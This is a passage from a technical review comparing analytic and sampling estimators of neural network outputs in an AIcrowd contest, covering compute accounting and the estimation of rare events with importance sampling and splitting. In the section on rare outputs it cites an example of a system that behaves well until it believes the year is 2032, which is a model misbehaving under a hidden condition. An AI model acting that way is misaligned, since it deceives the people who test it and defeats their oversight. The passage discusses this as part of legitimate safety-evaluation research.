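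When trim_qewas's full entry, which blends in some sampling, was also given the true skewness and kurtosis of each neuron, its raw error fell to between 0.8×10⁻⁷ and 1.5×10⁻⁷. That would beat the Kerdock entries, but nobody knows how to calculate skewness and kurtosis accurately at depth 32 within the budget.

trim_qewas calls such a result an upper bound on every idea that works through the replaced quantity. This is too strong. In the third row, the true variances made the error 8.5 times worse, because the estimator's other constants had been tuned to compensate for the wrong ones. A wrong value can therefore be better than the true one. trim_qewas's own entry provides an example: the true covariances in the last layer are about 25 per cent larger than the calculated ones, yet multiplying the calculated ones by 0.9985 from an early layer on reduced the squared error by 5 per cent. The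 tests are good evidence that more accurate formulas for single quantities will not help much. They do not exclude retuning several at once, or methods that carry different information from layer to layer, as Team Puffi's does.

### The second phase

AIcrowd chose the Phase 2 shape to help methods like cumulant propagation, but still expected 16 layers to challenge them. Submission 328274 blends covariance propagation with whitened sampling, and comparing its two halves shows how much the change in shape helped.

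In *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, the sampler had 2.65 times the raw error of covariance propagation and used about three times as much compute. If the sampler's error is inversely proportional to its compute, its error at equal compute would be about eight times that of covariance propagation. The true gap is probably larger, because the smaller budget allows only about 770 mirrored pairs, and whitening requires at least 1,024 at this width.

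The corresponding comparison for Phase 1 favored sampling. If covariance propagation takes as much compute as 2n passes in both phases, and the sampling errors are scaled to that number of passes, its error in Phase 1 is about twice that of the whitened sampler in submission 324497's tests. In Phase 2, its error is about a fifth of that of the whitened sampler in submission 328274. The change in network shape therefore improved its error relative to sampling by a factor of about 11, not far from the 16 that L²/n predicts. Closer agreement would be a coincidence, because the prediction is for plain sampling and the contestants wrote their samplers separately.

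Third-order methods gained even more. The best such estimator described in the previous section reached an error of 2.13×10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the compute budget. A whitened sampler with that much compute would have an error of about 2.6×10⁻⁶, more than 120 times as large. In Phase 1, the third-order method was clearly worse than plain sampling. The Phase 2 estimator also includes part of the fourth cumulants, so this comparison does not cleanly test the formula L⁴/n², but the direction of the change is clear.

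### Where the two methods cross over

The most direct evidence on the crossover is informal. jamesrahenry, who compiled the census, compared an analytic baseline with plain Monte Carlo at five widths and seven depths, using 48 networks for each combination at the greater depths. He posted the results in a forum reply and published the code and data, but nobody appears to have checked them independently. At depth 12 the analytic method won at every width. The next table shows the depth at which sampling caught up for each width, and the depth predicted by assuming that L²/n at every crossover equals its value at the width 256 crossover.

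| Width | Crossover depth, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | (32) |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The agreement is good, although the measured depths are too widely spaced to determine the exponent. They rule out a crossover at constant L/n, which would occur at depth 16 for width 128.

By this measure, the Phase 1 networks lie exactly on the boundary. The median ratio of the two errors there was 1.04, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.75 to 1.38. This seems to contradict the sevenfold advantage of sampling in submission 324497's tests. But the grid gives the sampler only 2n = 512 passes, the cost of the two matrix products in WΣWᵀ, whereas submission 324497's team gave it 5,000. Scaling that team's sampling error in inverse proportion to the number of passes removes most of the conflict:

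| Passes given to plain sampling | Its raw error | Error of covariance propagation relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 384 (1.5n) | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 0.55 |
| 512 (2n) | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 0.73 |
| 896 (3.5n) | 6.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 7.2 |
| 65,000 (full budget) | 9.0×10⁻⁷ | 93 |

The first three rows are all defensible estimates of the compute that covariance propagation needs. A program that skips duplicate entries of the symmetric covariance matrix needs about as much compute as 1.5n passes, which is close to the contest counter's figure. The full count given earlier for the algorithm, 7n³L operations, is equivalent to 3.5n passes. It is therefore fair to say that the two methods were near parity in Phase 1 at equal compute. Sampling led the contest because it can use the rest of the compute budget, which covariance propagation cannot.

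The ratio also depends on the grid's use of medians and plain sampling. The contest scores averages instead of medians. The outputs at depth 32 vary in only about three independent directions, so the squared error varies widely from batch to batch, and its median is about a fifth below its average. Mirroring and whitening reduced the error of plain sampling by a factor of 2.8 in submission 324497's tests. By contrast, the census reports that fitted corrections to the analytic estimate improve its ratio by a factor of 5 to 10, which would move the crossover to greater depths.

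### Official results

As of early October 2026, there are no final rankings for either phase, and AIcrowd has not published a report on the results or the winners' methods. The winners are due to be announced on 15 November.

The public leaderboard does not show which approach won. Two entries at the top, with adjusted scores of 9.5×10⁻¹¹ and 1.5×10⁻⁹, disappeared when the organisers recomputed the Phase 1 scores in August. Those scores were far better than any published technique could explain. The entry that then took first place, with a raw error of 3.63×10⁻⁸, had no public description either, so it could be a sampler, an analytic method or a hybrid.

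## How accuracy targets and compute accounting change the ranking

A test at a single compute budget cannot show whether a sampler or an analytic estimator is better, because the ranking can change with the budget. An unbiased sampler becomes more accurate with every input it draws, while more compute does not reduce the bias of an analytic estimator of fixed order. If the sampler has variance v per sample and the analytic estimator has squared bias β², the sampler becomes more accurate after about v/β² samples.

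In Phase 1, covariance propagation had an error of 8.37×10⁻⁵, which plain sampling matches with about 700 passes, or 1 per cent of the budget. In Phase 2, the third-cumulant estimator of 504aldo had an error of 2.13×10⁻⁸, and a whitened sampler would need 31 times the full budget to match it. No published analytic method reaches an error of 10⁻⁹ on the Phase 2 networks, so anyone who needed that accuracy would still have to sample, which would take about 650 times the full budget.

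504aldo's graded versions show the floor. The first three reduced the error from 4.46×10⁻⁸ to 2.08×10⁻⁸. Over the next seven, the share of the budget used fell from 51 to 25 per cent, but the error stayed between 2.08×10⁻⁸ and 2.15×10⁻⁸. Using 64-bit arithmetic changed the error by only 0.004 per cent, so rounding did not cause the floor.

### Raising the order at a fixed width

An analytic estimator may lower its error floor by tracking higher cumulants. Suppose its error is of size c_K(L/n)ᴷ, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, and the constants c_K do not grow with K. Going from order K to K + 1 then divides the error by n/L and multiplies the compute by about n. A sampler with n times the compute divides its error by n. Each additional order therefore loses a factor of L relative to sampling, or more if the constants do grow, so at a fixed width and depth sampling eventually becomes more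 accurate for the same compute.

This argument applies only to cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues leave open whether another non-sampling method could remain competitive with sampling as the target error goes to zero.

### The best number of samples for a hybrid

A hybrid can have both a bias floor and a fixed cost. Liston models it with four quantities: the set-up cost F₀ of the analytic calculation, which the program pays once per network, the cost c of each sample, the variance v per sample and the root-mean-square bias β. Above 10 per cent of the budget B, the contest's score is the error times the share of the budget used, so

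score(N) = (v/N + β²)(F₀ + cN)/B.

Multiplying out gives

B × score(N) = vc + β²F₀ + vF₀/N + β²cN.

Only the last two terms depend on N. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

N* = √(vF₀/(β²c)).

Each of them then equals β√(vcF₀), and the four terms form a perfect square:

best score = (√(vc) + β√F₀)²/B.

A program that draws fewer than N* samples makes little use of the compute it spent on the analytic calculation, while one that draws more spends compute reducing a variance that matters less and less relative to the bias. At N*, the ratio of sampling variance to squared bias equals the ratio of sampling compute to set-up compute.

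Submission 324497, the whitened antithetic sampler in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, gives realistic Phase 1 values for v and c. Its 10,000 passes used 15.93 per cent of the budget, so c is 4.33×10⁶ FLOPs per pass. The graded errors of this and an earlier version imply that v is about 0.0185. Because the sampler has almost no bias and needs almost no compute for set-up, it should score vc/B = 2.95×10⁻⁷.

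Now add an imaginary control variate that halves v, takes 5 per cent of the budget to set up (F₀ = 1.36×10¹⁰) and introduces a bias of β = 0.0005. The formulas give N* ≈ 10,800 and a score of 2.46×10⁻⁷, 17 per cent better than without the control. But the raw errors at equal compute show that this advantage depends on the budget:

| Budget used | Samples with control | Error with control | Error without control |
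|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,100 | 3.20×10⁻⁶ | 2.95×10⁻⁶ |
| 22% (N*) | 10,800 | 1.11×10⁻⁶ | 1.33×10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 28,200 | 5.8×10⁻⁷ | 5.9×10⁻⁷ |
| 100% | 59,600 | 4.1×10⁻⁷ | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |

At 10 per cent of the budget, the set-up takes half the compute. At the full budget, bias accounts for most of the error. The control helps only in between, and if β were above 0.0007 it would not help at any budget. (The example keeps the strength of the control fixed. Weakening it as N grows would limit the bias, but would not recover the set-up cost.)

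### The effect of the 10 per cent threshold

Extra samples carry no scoring penalty until compute reaches 10 per cent of the budget. Beyond that, more compute does not improve plain sampling's score. An earlier version of submission 324497, with 5,000 passes, used 7.97 per cent of the budget and scored 3.85×10⁻⁷. Doubling the passes improved the score by 25 per cent, to 2.88×10⁻⁷. Reaching the 10 per cent threshold accounts for 20 points of that improvement, and the rest is small enough to be noise. According to the write-up, the score is strictly worse on both sides of the threshold, but by its own formula the score is flat above it.

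amalgonim at first also believed that a sampler should stop at the threshold. In three local runs the error seemed to fall only as N^−0.89, which would make larger samples a bad bargain, and amalgonim designed the entry around this result. Four graded submissions, using between 10 and 94 per cent of the budget, later gave an exponent of 1.01. The raw error fell tenfold, from 3.09×10⁻⁶ to 3.05×10⁻⁷, while the score stayed between 2.88 and 3.42×10⁻⁷.

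For other methods, the threshold determines how much compute to use. Above the 10 per cent threshold, a sampler with some bias but no set-up compute has a score of vc/B + β²cN/B, which rises with N, so it should stop exactly at the threshold. A hybrid should do the same if its N* requires less compute than the threshold. An analytic estimator that takes very little compute, such as covariance propagation in Phase 2, gets no credit for using less than the threshold.

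### When the score improves and the error gets worse

Liston kept unusually complete records of how individual changes affected both the error and the score.

| Change | Raw error | Budget used | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate analytic centre at layer 8 | 8.72 → 6.15×10⁻⁷ | 31.8 → 52.5% | 2.77 → 3.23×10⁻⁷ |
| Pruning | 2.04 → 2.13×10⁻⁶ | 13.0 → 9.3% | 2.65 → 2.13×10⁻⁷ |
| Fewer samples | about 0.9 → 1.60×10⁻⁶ | about 25 → 10.5% | 2.21 → 1.67×10⁻⁷ |
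| Strassen multiplication | 1.218 → 1.218×10⁻⁶ | 12.5 → 11.2% | 1.52 → 1.37×10⁻⁷ |

The better centre's extra compute outweighed its gain in accuracy. A control at layer 24 was also more accurate than the version it was meant to replace, but it used 13.6 per cent of the budget and had a worse score, so the final entry has its control at layer 22. Removing neurons (pruning) raised the error by 4 per cent on 250 networks but improved the score by 20 per cent.

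Cutting the number of samples improved the score by 24 per cent, although the error rose by a factor of about 1.8. Liston attributes the improvement to the free allowance, but the new version still used slightly more than 10 per cent, and an unbiased sampler would have gained nothing from the same cut. Liston's own model of compute use suggests instead that the score improved because the estimate was biased, and more samples do not reduce bias. If all the program's compute went to sampling, the two errors imply that bias made up about 40 per cent of the original error. If part of the compute was fixed, the share was higher. The larger sample was therefore mostly reducing sampling error, which made up at most about 60 per cent of the original error.

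The same reversal occurs between contestants. The Kerdock entry by skye_nygaard had a raw error of 2.42×10⁻⁷, a fifth of the 1.22×10⁻⁶ of Liston's final entry, but its adjusted score was worse, at 1.55×10⁻⁷ compared with 1.33×10⁻⁷. Liston's entry used 11 per cent of the compute budget. If the Kerdock entry's error were inversely proportional to compute, it would be about 1.4×10⁻⁶ at that budget, slightly higher than Liston's. A later, simplified version of Liston's estimator, run with 60,000 inputs on 20 other networks, had an error of 2.57×10⁻⁷, roughly the same as that of skye_nygaard's entry, which used 66,048 directions.

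### Faster multiplication

Strassen multiplication changes the amount of compute an estimate takes but not the estimate itself, apart from rounding. Multiplying two matrices, each split into four blocks, ordinarily takes eight block products. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough, with some extra additions. A program can apply the same method to each of the seven products, and using it at three levels leaves (7/8)³, or 67 per cent, of the multiplications.

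In a test on 100 networks, three levels reduced the FLOPs that Liston's program used for matrix products by 18 per cent. The saving is smaller than a third at least partly because the contest also counts the additions. The graded entry's score improved by 10 per cent. 504aldo went to five levels in Phase 2. This change and better memory handling cut the share of the budget used from 36.7 to 26.8 per cent.

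Analytic methods and samplers both consist mostly of matrix products, so both can use Strassen multiplication, and a comparison is misleading if only one of them does. Wu and colleagues assume ordinary multiplication throughout, and the contest's Monte Carlo reference uses it too. Part of any Strassen entry's lead over that reference therefore comes from faster multiplication, which plain Monte Carlo could also have used.

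### Counting operations and measuring time

Wu and colleagues count FLOPs so that their results depend less on the quality of the code, but they also timed their programs on Nvidia B200 graphics processors. With two hidden layers, the analytic code was still faster than sampling. In deeper networks it was often slower, despite its advantage in FLOPs. Most of its running time went to a small fraction of the operations, which ran inefficiently in Python, and the duplicate cumulant entries added more. The team expects better code to bring the running time into line with the FLOP count, especially for wide networks.

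The contest's counter can also differ from real time. amalgonim found that it counted 16-bit operations the same as 32-bit ones, although the 16-bit ones ran 110 times slower. Phase 1 also added compute for time spent outside the counter. amalgonim estimated this time at about 0.4 milliseconds per array operation called, so one call added as much compute as ten forward passes. This outweighed the benefit of a correction to the first layer's covariance, which reduced the error by about 5 per cent but raised the total compute counted by 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it for time.

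According to 504aldo, Phase 2's 0.4-second limit on this time, not the FLOP count, determined how many levels of Strassen the program could use. Reusing memory instead of allocating it for each result cut the time from 0.33 to 0.17 seconds, which made five levels possible.

A change in compute accounting can change an entry's rank even when its predictions stay the same. During Phase 1, the organisers began to count 64-bit arithmetic at double the previous rate. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes the effect on submission 314695, an analytic estimator that used 64-bit numbers by default. Its raw error stayed at 5.89×10⁻⁶, but its share of the compute budget rose from 16.9 to 30.0 per cent, and its score rose from 9.97×10⁻⁷ to 1.77×10⁻⁶. Another entry kept its score because its compute use was still below the level at which it affects the score.

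### Errors in the measurements

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* warns of a trap in the contest's starter kit. Its sampling functions use the same random seed by default and fill the table of inputs row by row, so a small sample is exactly the first part of a large one. Someone who tests a sampler against a large reference sample is then comparing the inputs partly with themselves. If n inputs belong to a reference of M inputs, the expected squared difference between the two averages is

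v/n − v/M,

while the true error is v/n. With M = 2n, the sampler's error appears to be half its real size. With an independent reference the difference would be v/n + v/M, which errs on the side of caution.

Estimating bias from two sample counts is unreliable, as results in the same write-up show, although the problem isn't mentioned there. On 100 networks tested locally, doubling the passes lowered the error from 4.18×10⁻⁶ to 2.42×10⁻⁶, which implies a squared bias of 6.6×10⁻⁷. The same program's graded error fell from 3.85×10⁻⁶ to 1.81×10⁻⁶, which implies an impossible squared bias of −2.3×10⁻⁷. The claim that bias makes up 59 per cent of submission 317660's error rests on the same kind of fit. A safer method is to run the estimator twice on each network with independent inputs and average the product of the two errors. The random parts cancel on average, leaving the squared bias.

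Mean error over a few networks is unstable. In the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry reports that plain sampling's largest error on any network was 10 times the median at depth 24 and 22 times at depth 48. One hard network can therefore determine which method has the lower mean error. The 50 public test networks also look easier than average.

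The contest's own systems had some faults. amalgonim reported one that exposed other teams' results, and admits that seeing them influenced the entry. Others affected the operation counter, such as the fault that produced the score Liston disowned. AIcrowd asks contestants to report any operation that the counter counts incorrectly and not to work around the accounting.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

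A fair comparison has to run both methods on the same networks, because v and β vary from one set to another, and include enough networks that a few hard ones do not dominate. The reference answers must not share random inputs with either method. Both programs should use the same number format and multiplication algorithm, and the compute count should cover the same operations for both. The comparison has to fix either the compute or the accuracy and report the other, preferably at several levels. A single product of the two, like the contest's score, cannot show where a bias floor begins.

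The score also depends on the order of averaging. The contest multiplies error by compute share for each network and then averages the products, which is different from multiplying the two averages. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that Team Puffi showed the difference is the covariance between error and compute share. This difference changed the score of the team's own submission 327950 by less than 1 per cent, but it could matter more for a program that varies its sample count from network to network.

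Under some of these conditions, the largest claimed advantage for analytic methods in Phase 2 shrinks, but they still beat sampling. 504aldo puts the advantage at a factor of 200, based on a score of about 1.2×10⁻⁶ for pure sampling and 5.4×10⁻⁹ for the analytic entry. A whitened sampler would score about 6.6×10⁻⁷, which reduces the factor to about 120. Comparing that sampler with the last version of the analytic entry that didn't use Strassen multiplication, which scored 7.8×10⁻⁹, reduces it to about 84.

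## Rare outputs and importance sampling

The quantities estimated so far are averages to which most inputs contribute. A safety test may instead need the probability of an output that almost never occurs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a system that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a fake 2032 newspaper that convinces it. But they could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the inputs is convincing, and then estimate how often the system misbehaves.

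For such a target, the output is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and its mean is the event's probability p. The variance of one output is p(1 − p), so plain Monte Carlo has a mean squared error of about p/N. That is tiny in absolute terms, but as a fraction of p the typical error is

√(p/N)/p = 1/√(Np).

In a sample of N inputs, an event with probability p occurs Np times on average. A relative error of 10 per cent requires an average of 100 occurrences, which means 100 billion inputs if p is 10⁻⁹.

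Guessing zero has a squared error of p², which is lower than sampling's mean squared error of about p/N whenever p is below about 1/N. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 65,000 inputs, the event does not occur in 94 per cent of batches, and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others it occurs once, and the estimate is about 15 times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but their mean squared error is 15 times that of guessing zero.

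Balancing the inputs better hardly reduces the variance when the event is rare. Mirrored inputs can reduce it by a factor of at most about 1 + p, because even two independent inputs almost never both cause the event. Whitening also removes the error in quadratic terms, but when the event is a Gaussian quantity exceeding its mean by four standard deviations, linear and quadratic terms together account for only 0.5 per cent of the variance.

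### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, the proposal, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change with weights. Let f be the true density of the inputs and g the density of the proposal, and let 1_A(x) be 1 if x causes the event and 0 if it does not. Then

p = ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

So p is also the average of w(x)1_A(x) over inputs drawn from g, where w = f/g is the weight. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every input that causes the event. Its variance per sample is

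E_f[w(x)1_A(x)] − p²,

where E_f is the average over the original distribution. Plain Monte Carlo has w = 1, so a proposal helps if its weights are well below 1 on the inputs that cause the event. The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to those inputs. The weight is then p for all of them and the variance is zero, but building this proposal requires knowing p.

Suppose the event is that a standard normal z exceeds 4, which has probability 3.17×10⁻⁵. If the proposal is a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation 1, the weight is exp(a²/2 − az), and the first term of the variance is exp(a²)(1 − Φ(4 + a)).

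| Proposal mean a | Draws that exceed 4 | Relative error with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 560% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 98% | 18% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 330% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 46,000% |

Compared with plain Monte Carlo, moving the mean to 4 reduces the variance by a factor of 7,000. Moving it to 10 increases the variance by a factor of 6,600, even though almost every draw causes the event. Most of the event's true probability lies just above 4, where draws from this proposal almost never land. A typical run of 1,000 draws gives an estimate of around 10⁻¹¹, and the estimator is correct on average only because of extremely rare draws with huge weights.

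A proposal can also miss part of the event. If the event is that z is above 4 or below −4, a proposal centred at 4 almost never draws from the lower part. A typical run returns half the true probability, with no sign of a problem in the sample. The actual variance is about 70 billion times that of plain Monte Carlo. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains the remedy, which is to mix several proposals, each centred on the most likely point of one part of the event. A mixture centred on 4 and −4 brings the relative error back to 6.7 per cent.

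In 256 dimensions, small errors in the proposal compound across coordinates. In a bias-free ReLU network, for example, the input's direction alone determines which output is largest. A proposal that increases every coordinate's standard deviation by 20 per cent therefore cannot make any output more likely to be the largest, but it multiplies the estimator's variance by about 280,000.

### The comparison on small language models

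Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that use a network's internal values. (Gabriel Wu is not the Wu who worked on cumulant propagation.) The study, published in 2025, used small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, such a model computes a logit, which scores how likely the token is to come next. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest logit.

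The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, most of them random and all drawn independently. The eight input distributions included English words and hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs for each model and distribution. They tested the methods on up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per token.

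The simpler of the two importance samplers keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each token at each position by exp(s/T) and rescales. The average gradient s estimates how much that token raises the target's logit, and the temperature T controls how far the proposal departs from the original distribution. The other sampler multiplies the probability of a whole input by exp(M/T), where M is the target's logit, so it can favour particular combinations of tokens. A program cannot draw from this proposal directly, so it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that changes one token at a time and, in the long run, visits inputs in proportion to their probabilities under the proposal.

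The competing methods, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from its activations. The simplest fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the last activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Sorting lets the program count how many would produce the target token without checking each one. Both methods are hybrids because they need forward passes. Wu and Hilton did not test a purely analytic estimator.

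The loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
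| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

One of the importance samplers had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, but none of the methods was accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

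The budget also leaves out some of the computation that importance sampling needs. Both samplers need gradients as well as forward passes, and the Metropolis–Hastings version used extra runs, equal to half the budget, to warm up. They also need a new sample for every target token, while quadratic logit decomposition uses the same 65,536 runs for all of them. But extra runs would not have put the decomposition ahead. With a much larger sample, its loss levelled off at another bias floor, above the loss of the importance samplers, because the two parts are not really independent.

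A different weakness of importance sampling is that it must find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. No feasible search can find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random gives its probability immediately. The same weakness is central to the argument of the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), although ARC's own methods had not beaten importance sampling at the time.

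### Does importance sampling still lead?

Many of the importance samplers' estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted using the known probabilities of other tokens. Anyone who needed these methods in practice would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero, so they did not need the adjustment. They also added a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. Their method starts with activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's last layer. Each round keeps the vectors that come closest to causing the event, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them drop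 below that round's cutoff. If a tenth of the vectors survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

When the scoring penalized over- and underestimates roughly equally, splitting beat both importance samplers and quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition beat splitting because the decomposition tends to overestimate. The earlier lead of importance sampling therefore depended on how the estimates were scored.

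Splitting has its own bias, because the fitted distribution can be wrong in the tails and can include activations that no input produces. The reference probabilities are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error at 48 per cent.

Other recent work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, with a modified, less safe model as the proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of a proposal, and repeatedly shifts computation towards partial answers that look likely to end in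 the rare event.

### The tail test on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so each neuron's mean output is the probability that its pre-activation exceeds 3. These probabilities vary widely between neurons. According to the infinite-width formula, each neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of about 0.9 over inputs, and its mean varies between neurons with a standard deviation of 1.1. A neuron whose pre-activation has mean 0 would exceed 3 on about one input in 2,700, and one with mean −1.1 on about one in 500,000.

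The factorized algorithm with K = 3 used about as much compute as N = 5,695 forward passes. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1.8×10⁻⁶, its relative error was under 30 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo with 5,695 inputs has a relative error of 1,000 per cent at those probabilities, and would need about six million inputs to reach 30 per cent.

Besides plain Monte Carlo, the test included three baselines:

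- Gaussian extrapolation estimates the mean and variance of the pre-activation from samples and returns the probability that a Gaussian with those values exceeds 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from samples, and corrects the Gaussian probability for it in the same way as cumulant propagation.
- The third baseline always answers zero.

Cumulant propagation beat all the baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. Cumulant extrapolation came second, followed by Gaussian extrapolation, always estimating zero, and plain Monte Carlo. None of these baselines is an importance sampler.

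This order makes sense because tail probabilities are very sensitive to skewness. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the mean and the skewness is κ, the correction to the Gaussian probability is about

κ(t² − 1)φ(t)/6.

At a probability of 1.8×10⁻⁶, t is about 4.6 and the correction is about 17κ times the Gaussian probability, so ignoring a skewness of just 0.03 would cause an error of about 50 per cent. An estimate of the skewness from 5,695 inputs has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the skewness itself, so it does not solve the problem. Cumulant propagation calculates the skewness more accurately from the weights. But the factor of 17 grows roughly as t³, so small errors in the skewness matter more further into the tail. At low enough probabilities, no method was much better than estimating zero.

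### Choosing the proposal from the weights

An analytic approximation can also be used to choose the proposal distribution, with the estimate itself computed by sampling. Errors in the approximation then raise the variance but don't bias the estimate, because the weights f/g can be computed exactly. With a control variate, an inaccurate centre does cause bias.

For a random network, a simple version of importance sampling needs only quantities that covariance propagation already computes. Multiplying the weight matrices together, with each neuron scaled by its average slope Φ(α), gives a vector c that approximates the covariance of a pre-activation with every input coordinate. The program can shift the mean of the inputs from zero to a vector δ that is a multiple of c, which makes high pre-activations more common, and give each input x the weight exp(‖δ‖²/2 − δ·x).

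Nobody appears to have tried this on the networks in the tail test, and a rough calculation suggests that it would not match cumulant propagation. By the infinite-width formula, about half the variance of a fourth-layer pre-activation comes from the part that is linear in the input. If the other half behaves like independent Gaussian noise, the best shift reduces the estimator's variance by a factor of about 50 at a probability of 1.8×10⁻⁶, but matching cumulant propagation requires a factor of about 1,100. The sampler would also need a separate batch for each of the 256 neurons, whereas cumulant propagation covers them all in one calculation.

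A proposal that also used the nonlinear half could do far better. If it worked as well as the best one in the one-dimensional example, 5,695 inputs would give a relative error of about 3 per cent for one neuron. Wu and Hilton's results also suggest that linear proposals are too simple for deeper models. Their sampler with independent tokens, which relies on a linear approximation, had a higher loss with four layers than with one. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler's loss did not increase.

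More refined methods start from the most likely input that causes the event, which for Gaussian inputs is the one closest to the origin. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) describes how to find such inputs from a ReLU network's weights, and is the closest published match to an analytic proposal with a sampled correction. Its method represents each ReLU by a binary variable, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the input. It repeats the search until it has a point for every part of the event, then samples from a mixture centred on these points. The three ReLU layers in the tail test would need 768 binary variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number.

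*Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) uses a different method that does not require a ReLU network. It finds the most likely input that produces the rare event by optimisation, uses first and second derivatives there to identify the few most important directions, and fits a Gaussian proposal in those directions. With a network, the optimisation could find one part of the event and miss another, as in the two-sided example. No published study appears to have compared either method with cumulant propagation on the same networks.
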